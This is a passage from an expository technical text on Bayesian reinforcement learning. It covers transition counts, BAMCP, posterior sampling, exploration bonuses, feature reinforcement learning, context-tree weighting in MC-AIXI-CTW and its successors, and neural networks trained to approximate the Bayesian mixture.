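Observing outcome i multiplies this density by pᵢ, which raises the exponent of pᵢ by one. The predicted probability of outcome i is its count φᵢ divided by the sum of the counts. The agent keeps one set of counts for each combination of state and action. In RiverSwim, that is 12 sets of six counts, or 72 numbers.

The starting counts determine how fast the agent learns. Suppose an environment has nine states and the agent has observed one transition from its current state. If it started with a count of 1 for each possible next state, it gives that transition a probability of 2/10 of happening again. If it started with counts of 1/9, the probability is (1 + 1/9)/2, or about 0.56. The smaller counts suit environments with little randomness.

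With separate tables, however, the agent learns nothing about the current at the fourth position from its strokes at the third, although the two are probably similar. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes a partial remedy called parameter tying, in which the designer makes several state-action pairs share the same counts.

### Counts in place of the history

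Transition counts are enough to compute the posterior because the probability of a history in an MDP is a product of transition probabilities. If the agent has gone from state s to state s′ by action a seven times, that transition's probability appears in the product seven times, regardless of the order of events. Two histories with the same counts therefore lead to the same posterior.

The current state and the counts together make up the hyperstate of the Bayes-adaptive MDP introduced earlier. From state s with counts φ, action a leads to state s′ with probability

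φ(s, a, s′) / Σ φ(s, a, s″)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s″. The agent then adds one to φ(s, a, s′). Since the counts can grow without limit, there are infinitely many hyperstates.

### A continuum of candidates

The model class is now uncountable, because p can be any number between 0 and 1. Each value of p has zero prior weight, so the earlier error bound, ln(1/w), becomes infinite and no longer limits the error.

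A weaker bound takes its place. Suppose n strokes include k successes, and let C be the number of orders in which k successes and n − k failures can occur. Under the uniform prior, the mixture gives each order the probability 1/((n + 1) · C). A fixed p also gives all C orders the same probability, and since these add up to at most 1, each is at most 1/C. Therefore

ξ(h) ≥ μ(h) / (n + 1)

The dominance weight here shrinks as the data grow. The total expected squared error over n strokes is at most ln(n + 1), which is about 6.9 for a thousand strokes and 13.8 for a million. The average error per stroke goes to zero, but the total has no fixed limit.

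Hutter (2009) explains in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* why each unknown probability takes about ½ · log₂ n bits. A sample of n results determines a frequency only to within roughly 1/√n, so that is the precision worth recording. RiverSwim has 60 free probabilities, five for each of its 12 state-action pairs, because the six probabilities for each pair must add up to one. After a thousand visits to each pair, the total is about 300 bits. As before, the bound covers only the actions the agent takes.

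### Cheap updates, expensive plans

Updating the posterior takes one addition, but planning must account for every hyperstate the agent might reach. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number at Sᵗ after t steps, where S is the number of states. In RiverSwim, an agent that rules out no transition in advance must consider 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) sequences of positions for each ten-step sequence of actions. If it also compares different actions, the planning tree has about 62 billion leaves.

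Some branches lead to the same hyperstate. For example, going from A to B and back, then to C and back, produces the same counts as visiting C first. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) reports only a marginal improvement from merging such branches in its planner.

### Searching sampled futures

Their planner, *Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning* or BAMCP, explores only promising parts of the tree. Before each simulated future, it draws one MDP from the posterior and uses it for the whole simulation. At each step inside the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

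Q + c · √(ln N / Nₐ)

Here Q is the action's average return in earlier simulations, N is the number of times the planner has visited this point in the tree, Nₐ is the number of times it has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions the planner has rarely tried. After many simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average return.

A Bayes-optimal plan must account for what the agent will learn. BAMCP does this through sampling, without updating its beliefs during a simulation. Suppose a stroke succeeds with probability p, which is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. In 100 simulations that try a stroke, about 50 use each value. About 40 of those with p = 0.8 succeed, as do about 10 of those with p = 0.2. Among the simulations that continue after a success, about 80 per cent therefore have p = 0.8, which matches the posterior probability. This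 holds only if the planner chooses simulated actions without using the model it has drawn.

Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's values converge to those of a nearly Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. They have no useful bound for a limited number of simulations, and in some environments the search can take a long time to find a good policy in a part of the tree that looks poor. Convergence is also slow when two actions are almost equally good. In one bandit example, their values were 10.088 and 10.084, so choosing the worse action would reduce the expected return only slightly.

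The experiments compared BAMCP with other methods on several standard tasks. The "double loop" has nine states, the grid has a single rewarding cell opposite the start, and the maze has 264 states and three flags to collect. The agents knew none of the transition probabilities and could plan for at most 0.25 seconds per step in the double loop, 1 second in the grid and 1.5 seconds in the maze. Each method ran with its best settings for each task.

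| Method | Double loop, 1,000 steps | 10 × 10 grid, 2,000 steps | Maze, 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 32.7 | 965 |
| SBOSS: merges several sampled models optimistically | 371.5 | 21.8 | 671 |
| BFS3: tree search guided by bounds on values | 382.2 | 10.4 | 241 |
| BEB: bonus for rarely tried actions | 386.0 | 10.0 | 185 |

The numbers are average total rewards. The methods hardly differ on the double loop, but the gaps in the maze are much larger than the margins of error. BFS3 does badly in the maze because the first reward is many steps away, and its upper bounds stay too high until its search tree reaches that depth. An older method, which scores actions by their value of information, had reached 818 in the maze, but its planning time is unknown.

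Sampling only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs made BAMCP 35 times faster in the maze. It also let BAMCP plan on an infinite grid, where a complete model would have infinitely many parameters. On that grid, the agent received less reward when Guez and colleagues gave it a prior that swapped the properties of rows and columns.

### Following one sampled model

*Posterior sampling*, the MDP version of Thompson sampling, avoids the tree altogether. The agent draws a new MDP for each episode and only has to plan for that one. Malcolm Strens proposed the method in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a bound on its regret. With S states, A actions and episodes of τ steps, the expected regret after T steps is at most of the order

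τ · S · √(A · T · log(SAT))

Four times as many steps thus roughly double the total regret, and the average per step goes to zero.

The proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same probability distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret is therefore the average difference between the policy's value in the sampled MDP and its value in the true one. This difference shrinks as the counts grow, because the sampled transition probabilities approach the true ones for the actions the agent keeps taking.

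The expectation includes an average over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the agent may still learn slowly in some difficult MDPs, and that later variants add optimism to obtain worst-case bounds. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) improves the dependence on the number of states from S to √S.

The bounds can be far higher than the measured regret. Osband and colleagues ran RiverSwim for 10,000 steps in episodes of 20. Even without its constant and logarithm, their formula gives about 17,000, more than the largest possible regret of 10,000. The measured regret was about 69, compared with about 1,260 for UCRL2, an algorithm that plans for the most favourable MDP compatible with its data.

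Posterior sampling does not approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. In the earlier example with two unmarked doors and a window, every MDP the agent might sample specifies which door is right, so the agent never looks through the window and earns 5 on average instead of 9. If each episode starts again outside the doors, the agent chooses the wrong door at most once. Without resets, it cannot recover from choosing the wrong door.

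### Adding a bonus

An agent can also explore by planning as if unfamiliar actions gave extra reward. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proposed one such method, the *Bayesian exploration bonus* (BEB), in 2009. It uses the average transition probabilities under the posterior and adds β/(1 + n) to the reward of each action, where n is the total of that action's counts in the current state. The agent can solve the resulting MDP quickly because it treats its beliefs as fixed.

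For a horizon of H steps and β = 2H², the agent's value is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but about

S · A · H⁶ / ε²

steps, up to a constant and a logarithm, with high probability. This is polynomial, but for RiverSwim with H = 10 and ε = 0.1 it comes to 1.2 billion steps. The theorem also sets β to 200 in that case, whereas Guez and colleagues tested values between 0.5 and 20 and had to choose a different one for each task.

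The agent may approach the Bayes-optimal policy without ever finding the best policy for the true MDP. After 100 tries, an estimated average is typically off by about 1/√100, or a tenth, but a bonus proportional to 1/n has fallen to a hundredth of β. An unlucky run of results can therefore make the agent permanently abandon a good action. Kolter and Ng prove that for any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is an MDP in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of the optimum by a fixed amount infinitely often. Bonuses that shrink more slowly avoid this but make the agent explore longer than a Bayes-optimal agent would.

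In 2010, Jonathan Sorg and colleagues proposed a bonus that depends on the posterior variance. If the true MDP is drawn from the prior, then with high probability their agent is nearly optimal in that MDP on all but a limited number of steps.

### When the states are hidden

An agent can count transitions only if it sees which ones took place. A commuter whose trains depend on an unannounced shortage of drivers sees only the delays. She doesn't know whether Monday's delay came from a shortage, so she can't tell which count to increase.

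A *Bayes-adaptive POMDP* handles this by treating the counts as part of the hidden state, as *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) explains. The agent keeps a probability for each combination of current state, table of transition counts and table of observation counts. If a shortage is either present or absent each morning, 20 mornings allow 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences of hidden states. Some sequences produce the same counts, but the number of tables still grows, so updating now takes a lot of computation, as planning does.

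The agent can stop increasing the counts once they are large enough, which makes the number of tables finite and changes the values by at most a chosen ε. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that the number of tables is still very large. They also describe an agent that asks an expert for the current state and can then count normally, and another that proposes an action and asks whether it is right.

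### Choosing the states by code length

All these methods begin with a list of states, which a designer usually has to supply. Hutter's *feature reinforcement learning* tries to find the states automatically. It considers maps Φ that turn each history into a state, such as "the last two observations", and gives each map a cost in bits:

cost of Φ = bits for the states, given the actions + bits for the rewards, given the states and actions + bits for Φ itself

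If a map has only one state, the state sequence needs no description, but the rewards are hard to predict. If each history is its own state, no state ever repeats and the agent cannot learn any frequencies. The map that minimizes the formula lies between these extremes. The formula leaves out the observations themselves, so a robot need not predict every pixel from its camera if most of them are irrelevant to its rewards.

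In Hutter's small example, each observation is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the latest one. The agent considers maps that keep the last k observations. For 1,000 steps, his formulas give these costs, ignoring constants and the bits for Φ:

| Observations kept | States | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,096 |
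| 3 | 8 | 1,279 |

Two observations determine the reward, so a third only adds probabilities to estimate. Keeping one observation is worse than keeping none, because it requires more parameters and saves nothing overall. After only 20 steps, keeping none scores slightly better under the formulas than keeping two, because the extra parameters for four states outweigh the savings.

The agent searches for a good map by randomly splitting one state into several or merging several into one. It keeps a change that lowers the cost function, and occasionally one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck. It then estimates the transition probabilities and plans in the resulting MDP, with an imaginary high-reward state to encourage exploration. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) names finite automata as a more general class of maps. An automaton determines the next state from the current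 state and the next observation, so it can retain information about an event from long ago without storing everything since.

Hutter describes the method as a scaled-down, practical version of AIXI. But the cost formula is a principle for choosing a map and doesn't guarantee anything about reward. It also favours maps whose states behave approximately like an MDP, a condition his later work shows is stricter than necessary.

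### Merging histories that do not behave alike

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that an agent may merge histories with different futures if they are worth the same. One of his examples has four situations, which the agent merges into two states, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the two situations in state 0 differ as follows:

- The first gives a reward of about 0.24 and leads to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability.
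- The second gives no reward and always leads to state 1.

The merged process is not Markov, because the chance of reaching state 1 depends on which situation the agent is in. But both situations have a value of about 4.74. State 1 has a value of about 5.26 and state 0 about 4.74, so the first situation's value is 0.24 + 0.9 · (4.74 + 5.26)/2 and the second's is 0.9 · 5.26. (These values omit the factor 1 − γ, so the maximum is 10.) An MDP that averages the two situations' rewards and transition probabilities, with any weights, therefore gives state 0 the same value.

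The general theorem concerns the *action values* of a history, meaning the expected return of each possible next action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Suppose that, for every action, these values differ by at most ε among the histories in a merged state. The agent can then build an averaged MDP, find its optimal policy and use it in the real environment. The loss in value is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

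At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.2 out of a maximum of 10. At γ = 0.99, the same ε allows a loss of 20 out of 100, so a patient agent has to merge much more carefully.

Merging histories that have the same best action can still produce an MDP with a different best action. Suppose an agent maximizes only its next reward and merges two situations, one poor and one rich. Action α gives 1/6 in the poor situation and 1 in the rich one, while β gives 0 and 1/2, so α is better in both. But α always leads to the poor situation, and β leads to either with equal probability. An agent that keeps choosing α therefore averages a reward of 1/6, and one that keeps choosing β averages 1/4, so β is the best action in the averaged MDP built from this experience.

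If the merged histories have the same best action and exactly the same optimal value, the averaged MDP gives an optimal policy. Hutter left open whether the policy is still nearly optimal when the values are only approximately equal.

Grouping histories by their action values, rounded to a fine grid, needs at most

(3 / (ε′ · (1 − γ)³))^A

states for a loss of at most ε′, where A is the number of actions. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1, nine million states are enough for any environment, however complicated.

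This map depends on the optimal action values, and an agent that knew them would not need the map. Hutter proposes that a learning algorithm could search a rich class of maps for a suitable one, without checking whether the states are Markov, but he only sketches such an algorithm. The agent can estimate the averaged MDP by ordinary counting if the law of large numbers applies to its experience and it keeps trying every action in every state often enough. Hutter suggests that this may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs sometimes work well on problems that are not MDPs.

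Feature reinforcement learning plans with one map at a time, even when the data barely distinguish it from the alternatives. A fully Bayesian agent would weight every map and average their predictions, which is feasible only if it can compute the average without listing every map.

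## How can an agent average over a vast class of context trees?

An agent can average over an enormous number of trees without listing them if all the trees are built from the same parts. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published a data-compression method in 1995, *context-tree weighting*, that does this for models that predict the next bit from a variable number of recent bits. Veness and colleagues combined it with a planner that samples possible futures. The resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, is the best-documented direct approximation of AIXI. It learned several small games and mazes from experience alone. However, its memory covers only a few steps in the larger ones, and one simple card game took millions of steps to learn.

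### Trees with a variable memory

The agent records its history as a string of 0s and 1s. To use a *prediction suffix tree*, the agent starts at the root and reads the history backwards, taking one branch for a 1 and the other for a 0, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit is a 1.

Veness and colleagues give an example of a tree with three leaves, for histories that end in 1, 10 and 00. After the history 1110, the agent reads backward, first a 0 and then a 1, and reaches the leaf for 10, where the probability is 0.3. If the history had ended in 1, the agent would have needed to read only that bit.

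A model whose memory length varies can have far fewer probabilities to learn. A model that always looks back ten bits has 1,024 separate probabilities to estimate. A tree that looks back only to the most recent 1, up to a limit of ten bits, has 11.

The agent estimates the probability at a leaf by counting. If a zeros and b ones have followed the leaf's context so far, the *Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate* of the chance that the next bit is a 1 is

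(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

This is the counting rule from the previous section with starting counts of 1/2 instead of 1. After a single 1, it gives a probability of 3/4 that the next bit is 1, while Laplace's rule gives 2/3.

### One recursion for all the trees

The agent doesn't know which tree is right, so it keeps a single complete tree of depth D, called the *context tree*, with counts at every node. Each node represents a context, and its counts record how many 0s and 1s have followed that context. Multiplying the successive estimates for those bits gives KT(node), the node's estimated probability of the whole sequence.

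The agent then gives each node a weighted probability P. At the maximum depth, P(node) is just KT(node). Everywhere else,

P(node) = 1/2 · KT(node) + 1/2 · P(child 0) · P(child 1)

The first half covers the possibility that the tree stops at this node, and the second half covers the possibility that it branches. The value at the root is the mixture's probability for the whole string.

Take a context tree of depth one and the string 0101010. The first bit serves only as context, which leaves 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 to predict. The root ignores context, so its successive estimates for these bits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2 and 5/12, with a product of about 0.0049. The node for "the last bit was 0" has seen only ones, three of them, and gives them a probability of 1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 = 0.3125. The node for "the last bit was 1" has seen three zeros and has the same value. The root's weighted probability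 is therefore

1/2 · 0.0049 + 1/2 · 0.3125 · 0.3125 ≈ 0.0513

| Bits predicted so far | Root alone | Product of the children | Weighted probability | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1250 | 0.2500 | 0.1875 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.0234 | 0.1406 | 0.0820 | 0.786 |
| 6 | 0.0049 | 0.0977 | 0.0513 | 0.857 |

After six bits, the branching tree is 20 times as probable as the tree with no branches. The next bit is a 1, to which the branching tree assigns a probability of 0.875 and the tree with no branches assigns 0.5. Their weighted average is 0.857. Laplace's rule never gave the correct next bit of this sequence a probability above 1/2.

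### Why this is an exact average

At depth one there are only two trees, each with a prior weight of 1/2, and the recursion is their mixture written out. At depth two, each child's P is a sum of two terms. Multiplying the two sums gives four products, one for each way of branching or stopping at the two children. These correspond to four trees, and the root on its own is the fifth.

Each additional level squares the number of trees and adds one, which gives 26 at depth three, 677 at depth four and 458,330 at depth five. At depth 32, the smallest depth in Veness and colleagues' experiments, the number of trees has about 760 million digits.

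A new bit has exactly one context of each length, so it affects only the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom, which is 33 nodes at depth 32. At each of these nodes, the agent raises one count and multiplies KT by the estimated probability of the new bit. It then recomputes P from the bottom up. The work per bit is proportional to the depth D, while going through the trees one by one would take time doubly exponential in D.

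The agent saves computation by factoring the sum over trees, just as rewriting ac + ad + bc + bd as (a + b)(c + d) replaces four multiplications with one. The sum factors because the probability a tree assigns to a string is a product with one factor per leaf, and each leaf's factor depends only on the bits that followed its own context. If a leaf's factor also depended on bits that followed other contexts, the sum would no longer factor this way.

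### A computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity

The halves in the recursion also fix the prior. They correspond to a code for a tree's shape that uses a 1 for every branching node and a 0 for every leaf above the maximum depth. Leaves at the maximum depth need no bit, since no tree can branch there. A tree whose code is Γ bits long has prior weight 2^(−Γ), and these weights add up to one. The tree with leaves for 1, 10 and 00 has the code 10100 if the maximum depth is at least three, so its weight is 1/32.

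Γ takes the place of K in the universal prior. Both favour simple models, but only Γ can be computed by a program. Not knowing the tree in advance adds little to the mixture's log loss. On 3,000 bits, its total log loss exceeds that of the three-leaf tree with any fixed probabilities by at most about 23 bits, of which 5 are for the tree's shape and 18 are for learning the three probabilities. This bound comes from the original work on context-tree weighting, and Veness and colleagues use it in their proofs.

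But Γ measures only the size of a tree, and a simple rule can require a large tree. Suppose the next bit is 1 exactly when the last ten bits contain an odd number of ones. A short program can compute this rule, so the universal prior gives it a high weight. A context tree for the same rule needs all 1,024 contexts of length ten. If the maximum depth is above ten, the tree's code is 2,047 bits long, and the agent must learn each of the 1,024 probabilities separately.

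A designer can change the prior without losing the fast recursion. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) assigns weights to nodes and develops exact recursive algorithms for the resulting priors. *bacontrees* (2026), which describes a software package for these models, reproduces the original method exactly by using weights of 1/2 for nodes at the maximum depth and 1/4 for all others. A designer who expects long memories could choose different weights.

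### From bits to percepts

An agent has to predict percepts, not single bits, and its actions are part of the history. Veness and colleagues add the bits of each action to the context but never use them to update any counts. Actions can therefore influence predictions but, as in the general Bayesian update, don't count as evidence.

An earlier version of the agent, in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), used a single context tree for all the bits of a percept, while the later version uses one tree per bit. For nine-bit percepts, the agent keeps nine trees, and the context for the fifth bit includes the four bits before it in the same percept. Reward bits therefore never share counts with observation bits. The mixture over all combinations of nine trees is the product of nine separate mixtures, so the agent can still compute it exactly.

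Veness and colleagues prove that the total expected squared prediction error grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps under three conditions. The next percept must depend on a fixed number of recent steps, this dependence must never change, and the trees must be deep enough. They argue that an agent with a long enough lifespan comes arbitrarily close to the optimal average reward if mistakes in such an environment are also recoverable. They acknowledge that this second argument is not completely rigorous, because the leaf probabilities form a continuum and the self-optimizing theorem covers only countable classes.

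### Planning with sampled futures

The mixture is an environment, so in principle the agent could run expectimax on it. The largest game in the experiments has four actions and 24-bit percepts, and the agent looks four steps ahead, so a full tree could have about 2 × 10³¹ leaves. The agent instead uses a planner called ρUCT, which sampled 500 futures per decision in this game.

Each simulation starts from the real history and moves down a search tree that the planner builds as it goes. At a point it has already visited, the planner scores each action by its average return, divided by the range of possible returns, plus a bonus for rarely tried actions. This score is an *upper confidence bound*, which keeps the planner from abandoning an action after a few unlucky samples. BAMCP, the planner from the previous section, uses the same score without this division.

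The planner then draws a percept from the mixture, one bit at a time, and continues. When it leaves the part of the search tree it has already built, it picks random actions until it reaches the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the averages along its path. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the expectimax values.

BAMCP draws one model per simulation and doesn't update its beliefs while simulating. ρUCT has no single model to draw, so it updates the context trees with every imagined bit and must undo these updates before the next simulation. Copying all the trees each time would be slow, so the program reverses the changes bit by bit, starting with the most recent, which takes about as much work as making them.

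### What the agent learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks. They gave it the number of bits in each action and percept, but none of the rules. In each task, the agent first built its model while taking many random actions, and they then measured its average reward over 5,000 steps without random actions. The table gives the resources the agent needed to perform near-optimally.

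| Task | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells that look identical | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze, with only adjacent walls visible | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid without informative observations | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
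| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

In the tiger task, one of two doors hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening the other door has an expected reward of −6.5 after one report and about 6.7 after two reports that agree. The agent therefore has to listen more than once before opening a door.

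Rock-paper-scissors requires a less obvious plan. The opponent repeats rock after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random. Every move has an expected reward of zero against random play, but only scissors can lose to rock. After such a loss, the agent is certain to win the next round with paper. Playing paper right after each loss to rock and scissors in every other round earns an average of exactly 0.25 per round, which matches the agent's score.

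A simpler planner, which averages random futures after each possible first action and builds no tree, scored only 0.20 with the same learned model. On six of the other tasks, it matched or nearly matched ρUCT. The exception was the extended tiger task, where the agent must listen while sitting, then stand up, then open a door. ρUCT earned 3.97 per step on that task, and the simpler planner earned −0.97. Veness and colleagues conclude that an accurate model mattered more than deep planning in most of their tasks.

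MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task. U-Tree splits a group of histories into two states when a statistical test finds that their returns differ. It did well on most tasks, but its tests were so slow that 50,000 steps could take two days. Active-LZ, which bases its predictions on a Lempel-Ziv compression scheme, learned more slowly than MC-AIXI-CTW. It could not handle tic-tac-toe because it has to go through all 19,683 possible boards at each step.

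The hardest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. The agent sees nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight and rough signs of food, but not the whole maze. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it played better with more experience and more search time. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Nobody knows the best possible score. Veness and colleagues did not report scores for the other two algorithms on this game.

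### Where the approximation departs from AIXI

Context depth is measured in bits, so the number of past steps the agent can use depends on how many bits it takes to encode each action and percept. In Pacman, a step takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four steps. In the 4 × 4 grid, a step takes four bits, so the same context covers 24 steps. The agent cannot learn a pattern longer than its context, however much experience it has.

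Veness and colleagues write rewards as ordinary binary numbers, in which 99 is 1100011 and 100 is 1100100. These differ in three of seven bits, so the trees do not treat them as close. Veness and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect such an agent to handle real images or sound. *Soft Bayesian Context Tree Models for Real-Valued Time Series* (2026) extends context trees to sequences of real numbers, but does not describe an agent.

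AIXI plans to the end of its life, while this agent planned between two and twelve steps ahead, which is often too short for exploration to look worthwhile. An agent that looks four steps ahead would try the unknown lever from earlier only if it had more than a one in five chance of giving a reward. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions, nearly always at first and less often over time, so its exploration is not exactly Bayesian even though its beliefs are, for its class. In Pacman, it still acted at random on more than a third of its steps after 100,000 steps.

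As late as 2017, Aslanides and colleagues described these as the only non-trivial experiments with AIXI apart from their own.

### Better questions to ask about the history

*Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) modifies the recursion to average over a strictly larger class of models with the same asymptotic complexity. The new method compressed a standard collection of files consistently better than the original.

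Another way is to change what the branches test. Instead of a recent bit, a branch can depend on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the history, such as "Has the infection rate risen since yesterday?" One such question can replace a long context. The recursion still gives an exact average over all trees that split on these questions in a fixed order and may stop early.

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, built an agent called Φ-AIXI-CTW on this idea. A designer writes a large set of questions in a formal logic, and the agent selects the useful ones. It adapts the code-length criterion of Hutter's feature reinforcement learning but leaves out the code length of the states, so only reward prediction and the complexity of the questions count. To search the set, it draws many small random subsets, removes from each the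 questions that do not help to identify any reward, and keeps the questions that remain most often.

On four small tasks, the agent did at least as well as U-Tree and a similar method. The main test was an epidemic spreading through a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered and has one of three levels of immunity, so the network has about 10¹²²² possible states. The agent sees only test results, many of them missing, and can vaccinate or quarantine groups of people or do nothing. It started with 1,489 questions.

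The agent learned to quarantine almost all the time when the vaccine was weak, which ended the epidemic quickly. When the vaccine was strong, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined only at a few moments. The two comparison methods did not improve, and neither did the agent when a random forest, a standard method, chose its questions.

It also made the serious mistake of continuing to vaccinate people who had already been vaccinated twice, which brings no further benefit. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that none of the 1,489 questions could isolate this fact, so histories with and without earlier vaccinations looked the same. The designer's choice of questions limits this agent, as context length limits the original one.

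### Adding models during the run

If the questions turn out to be inadequate, a human could supply better ones later. But Bayes' rule gives no obvious way to weight a candidate added during a run, because the weight should reflect predictions the candidate never made.

Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, add a new model to a running mixture by treating it as if it had made the same predictions as the mixture before it was added. If a fifth model joins four that started with equal weights, it begins with one fifth of the total weight, however well the others have done. From then on, every model gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts rewards. Each model is itself an average over up to 2^(2^D) trees built from D questions.

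Suppose the environment behaves like one of the models supplied to the agent DynamicHedgeAIXI, and may occasionally switch to a newly arrived one. Then, for a fixed horizon, the total squared error in the agent's value estimates is at most proportional to the number of switches times the logarithm of the number of models the agent has ever been given.

The agent does not choose actions in a fully Bayesian way. It rates each action under each model by assuming that it will follow that model's own policy afterwards, then averages the ratings. Suppose that, of the two unmarked doors from earlier, the left is correct under one model and the right is correct under the other. Under either model, the agent would open the correct door after a pause, so it rates one step of idling as highly as a look through the window. It therefore has no reason to gather information that would settle which model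 is correct.

In the experiments, a program took the human's role. Every 4,000 steps, it replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one that had a larger share of useful questions. DynamicHedgeAIXI far outperformed U-Tree and the other comparison method on a small taxi task and on the epidemic task. It also learned faster than a version in which each new model was given the weight of the one it replaced, especially on the taxi task. In rock-paper-scissors, where two questions are enough, U-Tree found them quickly and played more steadily, though DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually reached optimal play.

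Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach shifts a huge burden of learning onto the human expert. They suggest that a program could generate some of the questions automatically.

### Predicting returns instead of percepts

The most recent successor, Kim and Lee's AIQI-CTW, uses context trees to predict the return that will follow each possible action, without modelling the environment. It is a computable version of their universal agent AIQI. In the 4 × 4 grid, it rounds the reward over the next 12 steps to one of 13 levels, writes the level in bits and uses context trees to predict those bits from the history. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, except when it occasionally acts at random. It doesn't simulate futures, so each decision takes much less time.

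The agent can learn from a return only once the return is complete, 12 steps later. It therefore keeps 12 sets of trees and uses them in turn, so each set has the result of its last prediction before it makes the next.

Kim and Lee compared the two agents on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid, with eight runs of each. Given the same computing time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward on all three. But MC-AIXI-CTW had only 200 simulations per decision, or 40 in the grid, and at most 10,000 steps of experience, while AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps. In the original experiments, MC-AIXI-CTW used 5,000 simulations to play rock-paper-scissors near-optimally and five million steps to learn Kuhn poker. The comparison therefore suggests that AIQI-CTW is better when computing time is scarce, but doesn't show which agent would do better with plenty of it.

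## Can a neural network learn the Bayesian mixture?

A neural network can, in principle, learn the Bayesian mixture. If its training data come from environments drawn at random from the prior, the predictions with the lowest expected log loss are exactly those of the mixture. In one setting where researchers can compute the mixture, the largest trained networks matched it almost perfectly. But a network that is nearly right on average can be badly wrong in a rare environment, and an agent that plans with the network may choose actions that lead to the very situations where the network's predictions are wrong.

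### Training the update in advance

The Bayesian agents described so far update their beliefs as observations arrive. *Amortized* updating moves most of this work into a training phase, so that each later prediction takes little computation. The designer draws an environment from the prior, generates a sequence from it, and has the network predict each symbol from the ones before, without any label identifying the environment. The designer then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its log loss and repeats with a new environment. (Engineers also call the parameters "weights", but they are not the weights on environments.)

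In the two-lever example, environments A, B and C have prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Out of 10,000 training sequences in which someone pulls the left lever twice, about 5,750 start with a success, and about 3,925 of those continue with another. If a share p of these 5,750 sequences continue with a success and the network gives success a probability of q, its average log loss is −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. The best prediction after one success is therefore 3,925/5,750, or about 0.683. The agent got the same number earlier by updating its three weights, but the network can learn it without a list of candidate environments.

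The same holds for whole sequences. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, split the expected log loss of a predictor ρ into two parts:

expected loss of ρ = entropy of ξ + KL divergence between ξ and ρ

The entropy is the loss of the mixture ξ, and no predictor can have a lower loss. The divergence is zero only if ρ assigns the same probability as ξ to every sequence that can occur, so a perfectly trained network makes the same predictions as the mixture.

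After training, the parameters stay fixed, but a network with a memory can still adapt because its activations, the intermediate values it computes, depend on the symbols it has received. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, passes a memory state from each symbol to the next. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, processes everything in its context window at each step. A success on the left lever changes the activations and therefore the next prediction, as it would change the posterior weights in the Bayesian mixture. Researchers call this kind of adaptation *in-context learning*.

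Limited memory puts a lower bound on a network's loss. In an example from Suwandi, the first bit is a coin toss and the second repeats it. A network that can no longer access the first bit has an average loss of one bit when predicting the second, and training cannot reduce this loss.

### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the universal prior. Nobody can compute that prior, but running random programs on a universal machine produces samples from it. Some programs run forever, so the researchers stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. They also limited each program to 200 memory cells. As such limits grow, the distribution of the samples approaches the universal prior.

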